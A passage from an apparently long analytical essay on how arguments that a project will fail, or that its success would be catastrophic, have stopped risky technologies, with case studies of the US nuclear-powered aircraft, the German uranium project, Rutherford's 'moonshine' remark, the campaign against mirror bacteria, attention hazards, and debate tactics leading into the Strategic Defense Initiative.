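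Experts had expressed doubts throughout. In 1948 a review group from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought some kind of nuclear flight was probably achievable with enough money and talent, but would not guarantee it. Its Lexington Report predicted the eventual cost of $1 billion, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, a history of the site where the engines were tested. In 1953 an Air Force science panel advised halving the programme because progress did not justify it, and the National Security Council decided to eliminate it. The Air Force kept it going on unspent money, and by the end of 1954 had an "urgent need" for the aircraft again.

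The new requirement was for a bomber that could cruise on nuclear power and make a supersonic dash near the target. This time the programme lacked suitable materials. Detailed design showed that the available ones would make the aircraft too heavy and its dash too short, and a senior Pentagon research official called the chance of reaching the required performance on time "almost nil". The government cancelled the bomber in December 1956 but continued the reactor work. Within four months the Air Force was planning flights again. Two Air Force panels then confirmed in 1957 that nobody could build the supersonic version with existing technology. One judged a slower, low-flying aircraft more feasible, and the other advised rewriting the requirement and flying a test aircraft first.

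The programme's own forecasts, which GAO's history records, were perhaps the best evidence against it:

| Date of forecast | First nuclear flight expected | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| April 1952 | 1956 or 1957 | 4 to 5 years |
| September 1955 | second half of 1960 | about 5 years |
| April 1957 | late 1963 or 1964 | about 7 years |
| July 1960 | by mid-1965 | about 5 years |

After eight years of work, the first flight was no nearer than it had been at the start. Some of the slippage came from changes in what the government wanted, so the table overstates the technical difficulty. Outsiders could not easily have compiled the table at the time, because Congress held its hearings on the programme in secret until July 1959. Official reviewers were not much better placed to track the delays. GAO found that they mostly served on temporary panels with few members in common, and relied on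 short visits and briefings.

By 1959 most of the argument was about what would count as success. Advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for the reactors, thought engineers could now build a nuclear engine to fly an experimental aircraft. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, did not deny this, but said the programme was at least four years from an engine that "can just barely fly". He thought the rush to fly had left too few resources for the reactor research that a useful aircraft would need. He opposed a flight programme but wanted to expand work on one of the two competing engines. His superior, the deputy secretary of defence, told Congress that nuclear aircraft offered no substantial improvement over ordinary ones.

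Kennedy (1961), in *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, adopted this stricter test. He called the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft "still very remote" and said that even a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. The outgoing administration had already proposed halving the work. Kennedy ended work on both engines and the airframe, but transferred research on reactors and heat-resistant materials to the Atomic Energy Commission. He presented the cancellation as a way to "cut our losses" rather than treating the billion dollars already spent as a reason to continue, a pattern called escalation of commitment that a later section discusses.

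The argument that the atomic airplane would fail ended the project by persuading President Kennedy, who controlled the money, even though the engineers still believed in it. General Electric, which was developing one of the engines, challenged Kennedy on both the airplane's usefulness and its cost, according to a newspaper report quoted in LA Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011). Time's *Grounded by the Budget* described "howls of consternation" from manufacturers.

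A more serious reply from the programme's supporters in Congress was that the doubters had caused the failure they predicted. In 1959 the supporters complained that seven advisory committees had examined the programme in a decade, that it still had no firm objectives, and that budget cuts would delay the next ground test by a year. GAO agreed that such a complex programme could not reach its goal efficiently while its objectives kept changing, though it did not judge whether the changes were justified. Steadier funding might well have produced a flight, but it is less clear that it would have produced a useful bomber, because the problems with materials were real and long-range missiles were taking over the bomber's task.

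Opponents could also argue that failure would be dangerous, because a crash could scatter radioactive material. In 1957 an official committee advised against any nuclear-powered flight over the continental United States that could release a significant amount of this material in a crash. The Atomic Energy Commission later refused to let its Idaho site be the flight-test base. These objections restricted where the aircraft could fly, but Kennedy's message did not mention them among the reasons for cancelling the project.

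### The German uranium project

Germany's Army Ordnance Office took charge of the country's nuclear fission research when war began in September 1939. The physicist Werner Heisenberg was the project's leading theorist. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), an account sympathetic to him, he had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was possible in principle, using either separated uranium-235 or plutonium, a new element that a reactor would produce. He expected either route to take many years.

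In December 1941, as the invasion of the Soviet Union faltered, German military researchers received orders to drop work that would not yield results in time for the war. Army Ordnance's February 1942 review of its uranium research, based on 140 secret papers, praised plutonium's promise as an explosive but said that nobody could yet reliably assess the prospects of making one. The office decided to hand the project to the civilian Reich Research Council. In June, Heisenberg and his colleagues told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that the technical difficulties made a bomb unrealistic in the time available. According to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, this meeting only confirmed the earlier decision, and Heisenberg asked for and received modest funds.

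Schedule is normally a weak ground for stopping a project, but this judgement was enough because the army wanted a weapon for that war. The judgement was also sound. Popp and colleagues estimate that the whole German programme cost about 10 million marks, while the American bomb project cost $2 billion. By the end of the war, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, alone were using nearly 1% of US electricity. Popp and colleagues think a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, and that a few plutonium bombs were barely possible if a concerted effort had begun by about mid-1940.

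Historians disagree about how much persuasion was needed. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, so there was nothing to abandon. In Britain in spring 1940, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls took a few days to write a memorandum on how a uranium bomb would work. They seriously underestimated the uranium required, but they gave officials something to act on. Popp and colleagues find no German equivalent and no German work on the fast-neutron reaction that drives a bomb. On this view, nobody had made a proper case for the project the army turned down.

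The historian Mark Walker thinks the German effort was more serious. He considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942, when the Americans began building on an industrial scale. In his account, the German scientists tried to keep their support and avoid being sent to the front. Heisenberg told political leaders that uranium-235 and plutonium would be explosives of unimaginable power, and that Germany should continue because the Americans were probably working on them too. This warning kept the project going, but it stayed small because he did not promise a bomb in time.

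Walker disagrees with Popp and colleagues partly over the word "try". Walker has written that the scientists tried, if trying means working as hard as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues argue that the scientists did not try even in that sense. They point out that none of the physicists took the initiative to work out how a bomb would function, and that German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, some of them by Heisenberg and other leading scientists.

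The German physicists' motives are also disputed. After the war Heisenberg and his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker claimed they had hoped the Danish physicist Niels Bohr would help persuade scientists on both sides not to build the bomb. Walker calls this a legend and thinks they wanted to learn how far the Americans had got. The account sympathetic to Heisenberg says only that he was happy to be spared a choice between working on a large bomb project and risking his life by refusing. If that is right, the finding that a bomb would take too long let him avoid the moral question.

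In both cases, the doubts came from government-appointed experts with access to secret results, and no outside critic persuaded a proposer. The German case also shows that one country's restraint may do little to restrain its rivals. The Allies did not know what Army Ordnance had decided. Peierls read the German physics journals and found no sign of a crash programme, but nobody could rule out deception, and the American project had too much momentum to stop. Heisenberg, interned in England in August 1945, at first refused to believe that the weapon dropped on Hiroshima was a nuclear bomb. His estimate had been right for wartime Germany but was of little use in judging what the United States could do.

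### Rutherford's "moonshine"

The best-known example of the failure argument backfiring is Ernest Rutherford's, though he was not trying to stop anything. In September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good evidence for this. Physicists in his own laboratory had split lithium nuclei with protons the year before, and each split released a great deal of energy. But nuclei repel protons because both are positively charged, so very few protons hit their target, and the experiment used far more energy than it produced.

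Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read a newspaper report of the speech. He later recalled being irritated that an expert could be so sure something was impossible. Neutrons, which another of Rutherford's colleagues had discovered in 1932, have no charge, so they can enter a nucleus easily. Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself and could yield energy on an industrial scale, or an explosion. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

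Rutherford's calculation was correct for protons, but he wrongly extended it to every way of releasing the energy. His speech may matter less than the legend suggests. The story depends on Szilard's recollections, and Szilard had already read an H. G. Wells novel that imagined atomic bombs. Szilard also did not know which element would work until uranium fission was discovered in Berlin in December 1938. But by then he had been looking for a chain reaction for five years, and in 1939 he helped draft Albert Einstein's letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb.

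Rutherford may not have believed his own public dismissal of nuclear energy. The historian John Jenkin argues in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011) that Rutherford privately suspected it might one day matter in war, and had advised a senior British defence official to keep an eye on it.

### What the argument gives away

Proposers learn what to fix from precise objections, and Szilard's response is an extreme case of this problem. When the Pentagon's experts found in 1956 that reactor materials were inadequate, the government shifted money into reactor materials. The Air Force considered an easier requirement after the experts found the supersonic one unattainable. Critics can avoid helping in this way by being vague, but then they are unlikely to convince anyone who understands the machine.

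The argument also loses its force if the project starts to work. A critic who has said only that it will fail has then given no reason to stop, and may have lost credibility. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb faced this problem when a workable design appeared in 1951, as have some people who forecast that AI would stall. An argument based on a physical limit that blocks every route doesn't have this problem, but such limits are rare. Doubts about components, costs and schedules depend on the state of technology when the critic raises them, so they can become outdated.

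People who accept the argument also have less reason to prepare for success. In early 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about experiments that might show a chain reaction in uranium. Enrico Fermi, who would later build the first reactor, thought the possibility remote. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. By Szilard's account, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions. A 90% chance of failure is about enough to stop the $10 million project described earlier, but it doesn't justify ignoring the consequences of success.

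### Why critics use it anyway

The failure argument has these weaknesses, but it does not require people to agree about values. A general who wants a nuclear-powered bomber and a pacifist who does not can both accept that its reactor will be too heavy. Army Ordnance could decide against building an atomic bomb without doubting that Germany should have one. A critic and a proposer with very different aims may share few other premises.

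The argument that a project will fail is also well suited to funders, who have other uses for the money and may have no attachment to the design. They need only good reason to think the money would do more elsewhere, not proof that the project is impossible. Neither General Electric nor Heisenberg's group asked to be closed down, and in each case someone higher up made the decision. A critic with limited time may therefore do better to approach a project's funders than its researchers, especially when a deadline is near or a large new payment is due.

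When a project is cancelled, its funders may spend the money on something else that is dangerous, which can be a problem for a critic who opposed the project because of its danger. When Kennedy cancelled the nuclear aircraft, he asked Congress in the same message for ten more submarines armed with nuclear missiles and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. Popp and colleagues write that Speer backed the V-2 rocket programme only after he became convinced that an atomic bomb was futile. The V-2 programme used some 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers, about a third of whom died.

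## When does the argument that success would be catastrophic stop a project?

Kennedy gave up the nuclear-powered bomber, and Germany's Army Ordnance Office gave up the atomic bomb, because neither expected a useful weapon in time, though both would still have liked one. The argument that success would be catastrophic is harder for proposers to accept, because they have to stop wanting the technology itself. Some of the biologists who hoped to create mirror-image bacteria did change their minds. In 2019 a team of them won about $4 million in American government grants to work towards creating the bacteria, and in December 2024 members of that team joined a public call for nobody to create them.

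### What mirror bacteria would be

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, and they melt at the same temperature. They react differently only with other chiral molecules, much as a left hand doesn't fit a right-hand glove. Living things almost exclusively use left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. Left-handed glucose tastes as sweet as the ordinary kind but provides no calories, because the body's enzymes cannot break it down.

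A mirror bacterium would have every one of these molecules reversed. Ireland (2026) explains in *Danger in the mirror* that it should in theory work just like a natural one, because each part would still match the parts it has to fit. Nobody has made one. McCarty and Moorhouse write in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that evolution is very unlikely to produce one, because a cell that swapped its molecules a few at a time would sicken or die partway through.

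Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute in California were two of the biologists who wanted to build a mirror cell. They describe the attractions in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*. The body quickly breaks down many drugs but has trouble breaking down mirror-image molecules, which a mirror cell could manufacture. The intellectual challenge was another attraction. "If we could make a mirror cell, then we could make anything," Adamala told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism*.

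In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. That year the foundation awarded grants to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Public funders in China and Europe supported related research.

The reversed chirality of mirror bacteria is the source of both their benefits and their danger. Viruses called bacteriophages kill a large share of natural bacteria, and single-celled predators eat many more. Both rely on chiral molecules to attack bacteria. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who studies the origin of life, said in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that it was "absolutely 100 percent sure" that bacteriophages could not infect mirror bacteria.

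The immune system has a similar weakness. Its first line of defence includes cells with receptors that fit molecules common to many bacteria. Almost all of those molecules are chiral, so the receptors may not fit their mirror images. If these cells miss an invader, the body may also fail to make useful antibodies, because enzymes must first cut up the invader's proteins so that immune cells can display the pieces, and those enzymes cannot easily cut mirror-image proteins.

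McCarty and Moorhouse give some indirect evidence for this. Mice injected with mirror-image proteins make no detectable antibodies against them, though they do make antibodies against the ordinary versions. People born with a rare defect in the molecules that display pieces of proteins to immune cells have infections all their lives and rarely live past ten, even with preventive antibiotics. Insects, plants and other animals also detect bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect them too.

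Mirror bacteria could not digest most natural sugars. They could live on molecules that have no handedness, such as glycerol, which is present in blood, but they would probably grow slowly. They could still be dangerous if they died even more slowly. If one cell's descendants increased by 10% a day and had unlimited food, they would outnumber all the bacteria now on Earth in about two years. Food would run short long before then, but the bacteria could already be very numerous. Doctors might treat some patients with mirror-image antibiotics, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

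### How the biologists changed their minds

The basic argument dates back to at least 1992, when James Brewster and Michael Laskowski of Purdue University wrote to the journal Science after chemists had made a mirror-image version of an HIV enzyme. They warned that escaped mirror life would have a "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life, and said that anyone who hoped to create it should consider this first. The letter had little effect. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), Stanford microbiologist David Relman says that twenty years ago the danger seemed almost purely theoretical because chemists were so far from making a whole organism.

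By 2019 they were closer, but few people could tell by how much. Glass recalls that the chemists did not know how far biologists had got in assembling cells from parts, and the biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. No immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the Virginia meeting.

The worry came from outside the field. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone in its biosecurity group suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019 the foundation began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt had pioneered the gene drive, a way to spread an engineered gene through a wild population, and had then urged caution about using it. He read about microbial growth, predators and immunity, and became alarmed. He was not an expert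 in most of these subjects, so he began calling people who were. In February 2022 he described the problem to Relman at a restaurant outside Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something.

Relman could not find the mistake, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he asked. "Something about it was new to every person," he told Ornes. He then worked with Szostak and a group of researchers to see whether anyone could make a good case that mirror life would not wipe out humanity. The group included Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 grants. From late 2023 this became a formal exercise in which experts tried to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Adamala came to believe the hypothesis, though she told Zadeh that the change was "very gradual". She was embarrassed that she had not raised the danger herself.

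Glass changed his mind in early 2024, when Relman visited him with James Wagstaff, a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy. At first he thought the danger could not be real. He said he began to feel ill as they went through the arguments and counterarguments, because much of his work over the previous 20 years might be preparing the way for a catastrophe.

The immunologist Timothy Hand, who had not worked on mirror cells, was not worried when he heard about them in 2024, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the steps that come before antibodies. The cells that first detect and seize an invader use chiral receptors and proteins, so the body might never get as far as making antibodies against a mirror cell.

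Michael Kay, an expert on mirror-image drugs at the University of Utah, was a third biologist who had hoped to help create mirror life. He now thinks it should stay hypothetical, according to the university.

These scientists gave up a long-held ambition without having to leave their fields. Adamala and Glass had started work on a mirror cell around 2018 and had expected the research to succeed in the coming decades. They dropped it but could continue with ordinary synthetic cells, which both had worked on for much of their careers. Kay could keep studying mirror-image drugs because chemists can make them without a mirror organism.

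### From a warning to a funding ban

Before publishing anything, the group briefed the White House, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and several research funders. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries, including two Nobel laureates, published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in Science. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. The accompanying 299-page technical report, which uses the words "may" and "possible" hundreds of times, put mirror life about ten to thirty years away.

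In 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine all held meetings or talks on the subject. Around the time of the Manchester conference, Glass said that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror cells would be bad, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of Mirror Life* (2025). The disagreement was over what else to restrict. Ireland, Zadeh and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* record the main responses from institutions and experts:

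| When | Who | Response |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2025 | 96 experts from more than 20 countries | Called for governance to prevent the creation of mirror life |
| October 2025 | UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse |
| By February 2026 | Several American funders | Refused to pay for research aimed at creating mirror life |
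| By February 2026 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium |
| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum |
| July 2026 | The US government | Barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms |

The American ban is one line in a wider policy. The United States Government (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Universities that receive federal money for biology must also report any such work they do with private money. The policy does not ban privately funded work, and doing so would require further legislation.

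Later that month the research organisation RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026). They advise the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so, and to work with China above all. In September scientists met again in Singapore. Their hosts wrote in *The Straits Times* that there was still no binding global prohibition and no consensus on how early in the research a prohibition should begin.

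The scientists who warned against making mirror bacteria do not believe that anyone is now trying to make them. The American and European projects with this goal have shrunk or ended. The argument therefore did stop people from pursuing the goal, some of them through persuasion alone, well before any government acted. Nobody can show that it prevented the creation of a mirror bacterium, since the work might have stalled for years anyway.

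### Zhu's objection

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, runs one of the leading laboratories in mirror-image biology. Zhu (2025) argued in Nature that a mirror organism "lies well beyond the reach of present-day science" and that restricting basic research because of it would be premature.

Zhu has firsthand experience of the practical difficulties. A mirror bacterium would need hundreds to thousands of different components, some of which nobody has yet characterised even in their natural form. His group took nearly four years to synthesise one mirror-image protein fragment about 470 amino acids long, the longest so far. When Zhu wrote, the group had been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror-image ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, and was still years from finishing it. Even with a finished ribosome, all the parts would have to fold correctly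 and come together as a working cell, which nobody had yet managed with natural parts.

Zhu uses the difficulty of creating mirror life as a reason not to stop, whereas difficulty was a reason to stop the nuclear aircraft and German bomb projects.

The earlier formula for the public's expected harm, p × r × L, shows why this can be sound and helps locate the disagreement. In the earlier example, success has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with a loss to the public of 1,000. If the chance of success is only 1%, the expected harm is 1. A restriction that sacrifices medicines worth 20 would not be worthwhile, but one that sacrifices almost nothing would be. The public would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, because hardly anyone can name a benefit that only a living mirror cell would provide. It might lose a great deal by giving up mirror ribosomes, which Zhu expects to speed up drug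 discovery drastically by producing mirror-image peptides in bulk.

Zhu's position follows this pattern. He says that prohibiting the creation of molecules or organisms that could endanger health or the environment "should be uncontroversial", and he has joined other researchers in a voluntary commitment to prevent it. He opposes a moratorium on the research leading up to that point, but Glass told Zadeh that a mirror ribosome would change the ten-to-thirty-year estimate.

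The size of the possible disaster complicates this calculation. Esvelt argues that gaining a small fraction of the economy does not justify risking humanity's whole future. If L is that large, even a tiny chance of success justifies a costly ban. But Zhu says of moratoria on such distant possibilities that the same reasoning would call for precautions against many dangers in chemistry, physics and computer science. Esvelt therefore needs to explain why mirror life deserves a ban and other remote dangers do not. The best candidate for an explanation is the specific biological mechanism by which mirror life would cause harm.

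Zhu would rather wait to make rules until someone assembles a self-replicating cell of the natural kind from biological parts. He says there will still be time then, because a mirror version will be much harder to make. McCarty and Moorhouse believe that most of the difficulty lies in making any artificial cell at all, and that the same methods could then produce a mirror one. Zhu has the better evidence on how hard the chemistry is today, but his proposal depends on mirror cells remaining much harder to make as the chemistry improves.

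Zhu's checkpoint may also arrive soon. In 2026, within about a year of his article, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported SpudCell, a synthetic cell of natural handedness assembled from non-living components. It is not fully alive, but it could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Kalra and colleagues doubt that waiting for warning signs can work at all, because there are few reliable ones and it might already be too late by the first successful experiment.

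Other critics question whether mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, thinks they would compete badly with natural bacteria for food. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he compared the alarm to banning the transistor because of cybercrime 30 years later. Some chemists point out that glycans, the complex sugars on cell surfaces, occur naturally in both left-handed and right-handed forms, and that immune systems recognise both. A mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune reaction than mirror proteins do alone.

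The biosecurity adviser Alexander Titus argues that scientists have repeatedly called for bans on biotechnology after imagining the worst, and that "the disasters never arrived, but the benefits did", according to *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post that takes his side. This is a fair reason to examine each new warning closely. But precautions may have helped to prevent some of those disasters, and the historical record could not include one that ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to keep it.

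Further research could settle part of the dispute without anyone making a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to check whether immune cells detect mirror-image bacterial components, and he thinks this check should not be hard. At a National Academies workshop in September 2025, participants listed many such questions and said that significant evidence was missing (*Mirror Image Biology*, 2026). Ellington, despite his doubts about the danger, suggested there that a mirror ribosome might be a sensible red line.

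### Which conditions made the difference?

The campaigners against mirror life had several advantages. They could describe exactly how the harm would happen, and the people who caused it would be harmed too. Some of the critics had themselves worked towards creating mirror life. Few laboratories wanted to build a mirror organism, and chemists could get most of the benefits in safer ways. One case cannot show how much each advantage contributed, but there is better evidence for some than for others.

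Hand and Glass both testify that the detail of the mechanism mattered. Hand had a reasonable objection and dropped it when he found the specific step where it failed. Glass was also skeptical at first, but was persuaded as he worked through the arguments one by one. The two Purdue chemists had described the basic mechanism in 1992, but persuaded hardly anyone. Experts seem to be persuaded only when the mechanism is detailed enough to test and the technology is close enough to make testing it worthwhile.

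The best evidence on safer routes comes from comparing mirror cells with mirror ribosomes. Chemists can already make small mirror-image molecules without any living mirror organism. One example is etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids. Adamala and Glass mention this when they explain why a ban would sacrifice little. Mirror ribosomes have no equally good substitute, and the same campaigners, using the same argument, have not persuaded Zhu about them. The comparison isn't perfect, because a ribosome is less dangerous than a bacterium.

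The role of insiders is easy to exaggerate. A foundation and a gene-drive researcher raised the alarm, and a microbiologist from outside the field spread it. The researchers trying to build mirror cells were among the last to hear. They mattered more afterwards, as messengers. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth heard Glass brief a security committee in late 2024 and was horrified, partly because she had never seen him seriously worried before. And when someone has just abandoned the project, nobody can put their warning down to ignorance or rivalry.

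Adamala and Glass say very few laboratories were interested in creating mirror life. This made it less likely that one of them would misjudge the danger and go ahead alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The campaigners could also speak to many of the leading researchers in person, as Relman and Wagstaff did with Glass. Virus hunting, which a later section discusses, had many more participants and funders.

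It is harder to show that the threat to the proposers themselves made a difference. In theory, this threat should matter most between rival states, because a state has little reason to want a weapon that would kill its own people too. But no state is known to be racing to build mirror bacteria, so this is untested. The scientists who changed their minds talk about the danger to the world, which they would presumably have cared about even if they themselves had been safe. Kalra and colleagues also warn that the threat will not deter people who reject the science, or who believe they could control the organism or use it as a weapon.

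The campaigners were also lucky in their timing. The project was small, mostly publicly funded and decades from completion, so no company or army depended on it. Nobody had spent a billion dollars on it, as the US government had on the nuclear aircraft.

### Warnings that give people ideas

A critic who explains how a technology could cause a disaster also explains it to anyone who wants to cause one. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where drawing attention to a dangerous idea increases the risk, even if the idea is already public. An enemy has to search through countless ways of doing harm to find the most effective, and experts who talk mainly about one kind of weapon shorten that search. The better they are at identifying their own side's weaknesses, the more useful their discussion is to the enemy.

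Warning that a technology would be catastrophic can draw actors to it, and al-Qaeda is the best-known example. In April 1999 one of its leaders, generally thought to be Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote a memo about chemical and biological weapons. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul and published it in The Atlantic in 2004. According to the memo, al-Qaeda became aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them. The group then started a small weapons programme, which is not known to have produced anything usable before the invasion of Afghanistan disrupted it in 2001.

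The memo is strong evidence that warnings can reach the wrong readers, but weaker evidence that they caused the programme, because it is one man's explanation, written after the fact. Al-Qaeda could also have got the idea from Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Governments can react in the same way. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, in which he also suggested that Germany might be interested in atomic bombs, helped to start the American bomb project. In Britain, Frisch and Peierls's memorandum led to the MAUD Committee, which reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The London Review of Books' *If Life Went Widdershins* points out that the committee's members, like the mirror-life scientists, described themselves as sceptics whom the evidence gradually convinced. The committee's conversion helped to get the bomb built, because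 Britain was at war and feared that Germany would build one first.

The attention hazard is a particular problem for the catastrophe argument, because the detail that persuades experts may also help someone with bad intentions. A vague warning would be safer to publish, but it probably would not have convinced Hand or Glass. The mirror-life group dealt with this partly by choosing its audience. For nearly three years after Esvelt's dinner with Relman, its members mostly talked to specialists in private. They then briefed governments before finally publishing, at a time when they estimated that nobody could build the organism for at least a decade.

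This did not remove the hazard. The technical report discusses feasibility as well as danger, and George Church, a Harvard geneticist who co-wrote the warning, has said that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from the published research. But silence would also have been risky, because laboratories had been making mirror-image molecules in the open for decades, and well-meaning scientists might have gone on towards a mirror cell without knowing the danger. Kalra and colleagues think secrecy is impossible, because the materials and skills are available worldwide, and harmful, because it would make states suspicious of each other. They still advise American officials to avoid statements that might start a competition. A mirror bacterium should appeal less to most attackers than an ordinary weapon, since they could not protect their own side from it.

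Publishing the warning about mirror life was probably the right choice. The case for publishing would be weaker if a few people could soon build the dangerous technology, or if so few people needed the warning that they could be told privately.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel worries about a different audience, the investors and officials who decide which technologies matter. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Such critics accept the promoters' most extravagant claims about what a technology can do, but say it will transform society for the worse instead of the better. The public still hears that the product is immensely powerful. Vinsel thinks this helps the promoters and distracts people from the duller problems that real technologies cause.

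Titus makes a related complaint, telling Zadeh that mirror life distracts from measurable biological threats. He considers biosecurity underfunded and says it can get serious attention only by attaching itself to a dramatic moment. He fears that the field is raising false alarms that will lead people to ignore real ones. The campaigners did gain from the alarm, including a new organisation to study the risk, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund.

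Vinsel's complaint about hype applies only to criticism that exaggerates. Any warning that a technology would be catastrophically powerful has to call it powerful, so his complaint can't settle whether the warning is true. Mirror life also had few of the promoters he has in mind. There was no product to sell, and the scientists who raised the alarm were criticizing their own earlier research and stressing how little anyone would gain from a mirror cell. If their warning had attracted support for the field, funders should have put more money into it, but they withdrew.

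His complaint is more serious when investors or rival governments back a technology. They may hear a warning that a machine could overpower its enemies as a reason to buy one. Critics can reduce this risk by explaining why the owner could not control the result, as the mirror-life scientists did, instead of dwelling on how powerful the technology would be.

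## Can both arguments be made at once?

A critic who worries that warning about a dangerous technology will advertise it may want to add that the technology probably won't work. Whether the two claims are compatible depends on how strongly the critic states them and what each one is about.

Critics can consistently argue that a project will probably fail and that it would be disastrous if it worked. The first claim is about the likelihood of technical success, and the second is about its consequences. A householder can likewise think a fire unlikely and still expect one to be ruinous. But "it cannot work" and "it will destroy us" cannot both be true if the destruction depends on the technology working. Critics seldom intend to claim both, but they slip into it because a flat prediction is easier to remember than a probability.

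Flat predictions that a project will fail and that it will do harm are compatible if they concern different results. A drug can fail to cure a disease and still poison the patient. A project can also build exactly what it planned, fail to serve its backers' purpose, and leave something dangerous behind. Hirschman's remark that a reform can hardly have no effect and a terrible effect at once doesn't rule this out, because the intended effect may be missing while a different one is terrible. A critic can also consistently argue that the failure itself would be dangerous, since predicting a reactor meltdown is predicting a failure.

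Two arguments can be consistent and still undermine each other. By the earlier arithmetic, doubts about feasibility give a proposer more reason to quit but a regulator less reason to step in.

### What competitive debaters do about it

In American policy debate, a contest between school or university teams, one side proposes a plan and the other opposes it. The opponents can attack the plan's "solvency" by denying that it would solve the problem. They can also argue a "disadvantage", a harm the plan would cause. Debaters call a solvency attack "defence" because at best it reduces the plan's benefit to nothing. They call a disadvantage "offence" because it gives the judge a reason to prefer doing nothing.

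Suppose opponents of a missile shield argue both that the interceptors will miss and that Russia will build more missiles for fear of losing its power to retaliate. The team proposing the shield can use the first argument to answer the second, which is the opponents' strongest. If the interceptors will miss, Russia has nothing to fear and therefore no reason to build more missiles.

If the proposing team concedes that the project would fail, it gives up the benefit it had claimed, so the concession helps only if the plan has some other benefit, such as jobs or useful research. Real projects usually have one. The opponents can respond by arguing that the harm comes from something that would happen whether or not the interceptors hit. For instance, Russian planners could not know in advance that the shield would fail, so they would have to prepare for the possibility that it worked.

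Debaters also warn against the "double turn". Suppose supporters say that a missile shield would make cities safer, and that this would be good. One critic replies that the shield would prompt the other side to build so many extra missiles that cities would end up more exposed. Another replies that exposed cities keep the peace, because neither side dares to attack. Each reply is reasonable alone, but together they imply that the shield would keep the peace by leaving cities more exposed.

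Debaters often start with inconsistent arguments and drop the weaker ones before the end, and many judges allow this. A scientist who has published a claim cannot withdraw it so easily. Debate judges also hear everything, whereas a government can tell its legislature that a weapon will work and its rivals that they need not worry.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of them based in orbit, that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight.

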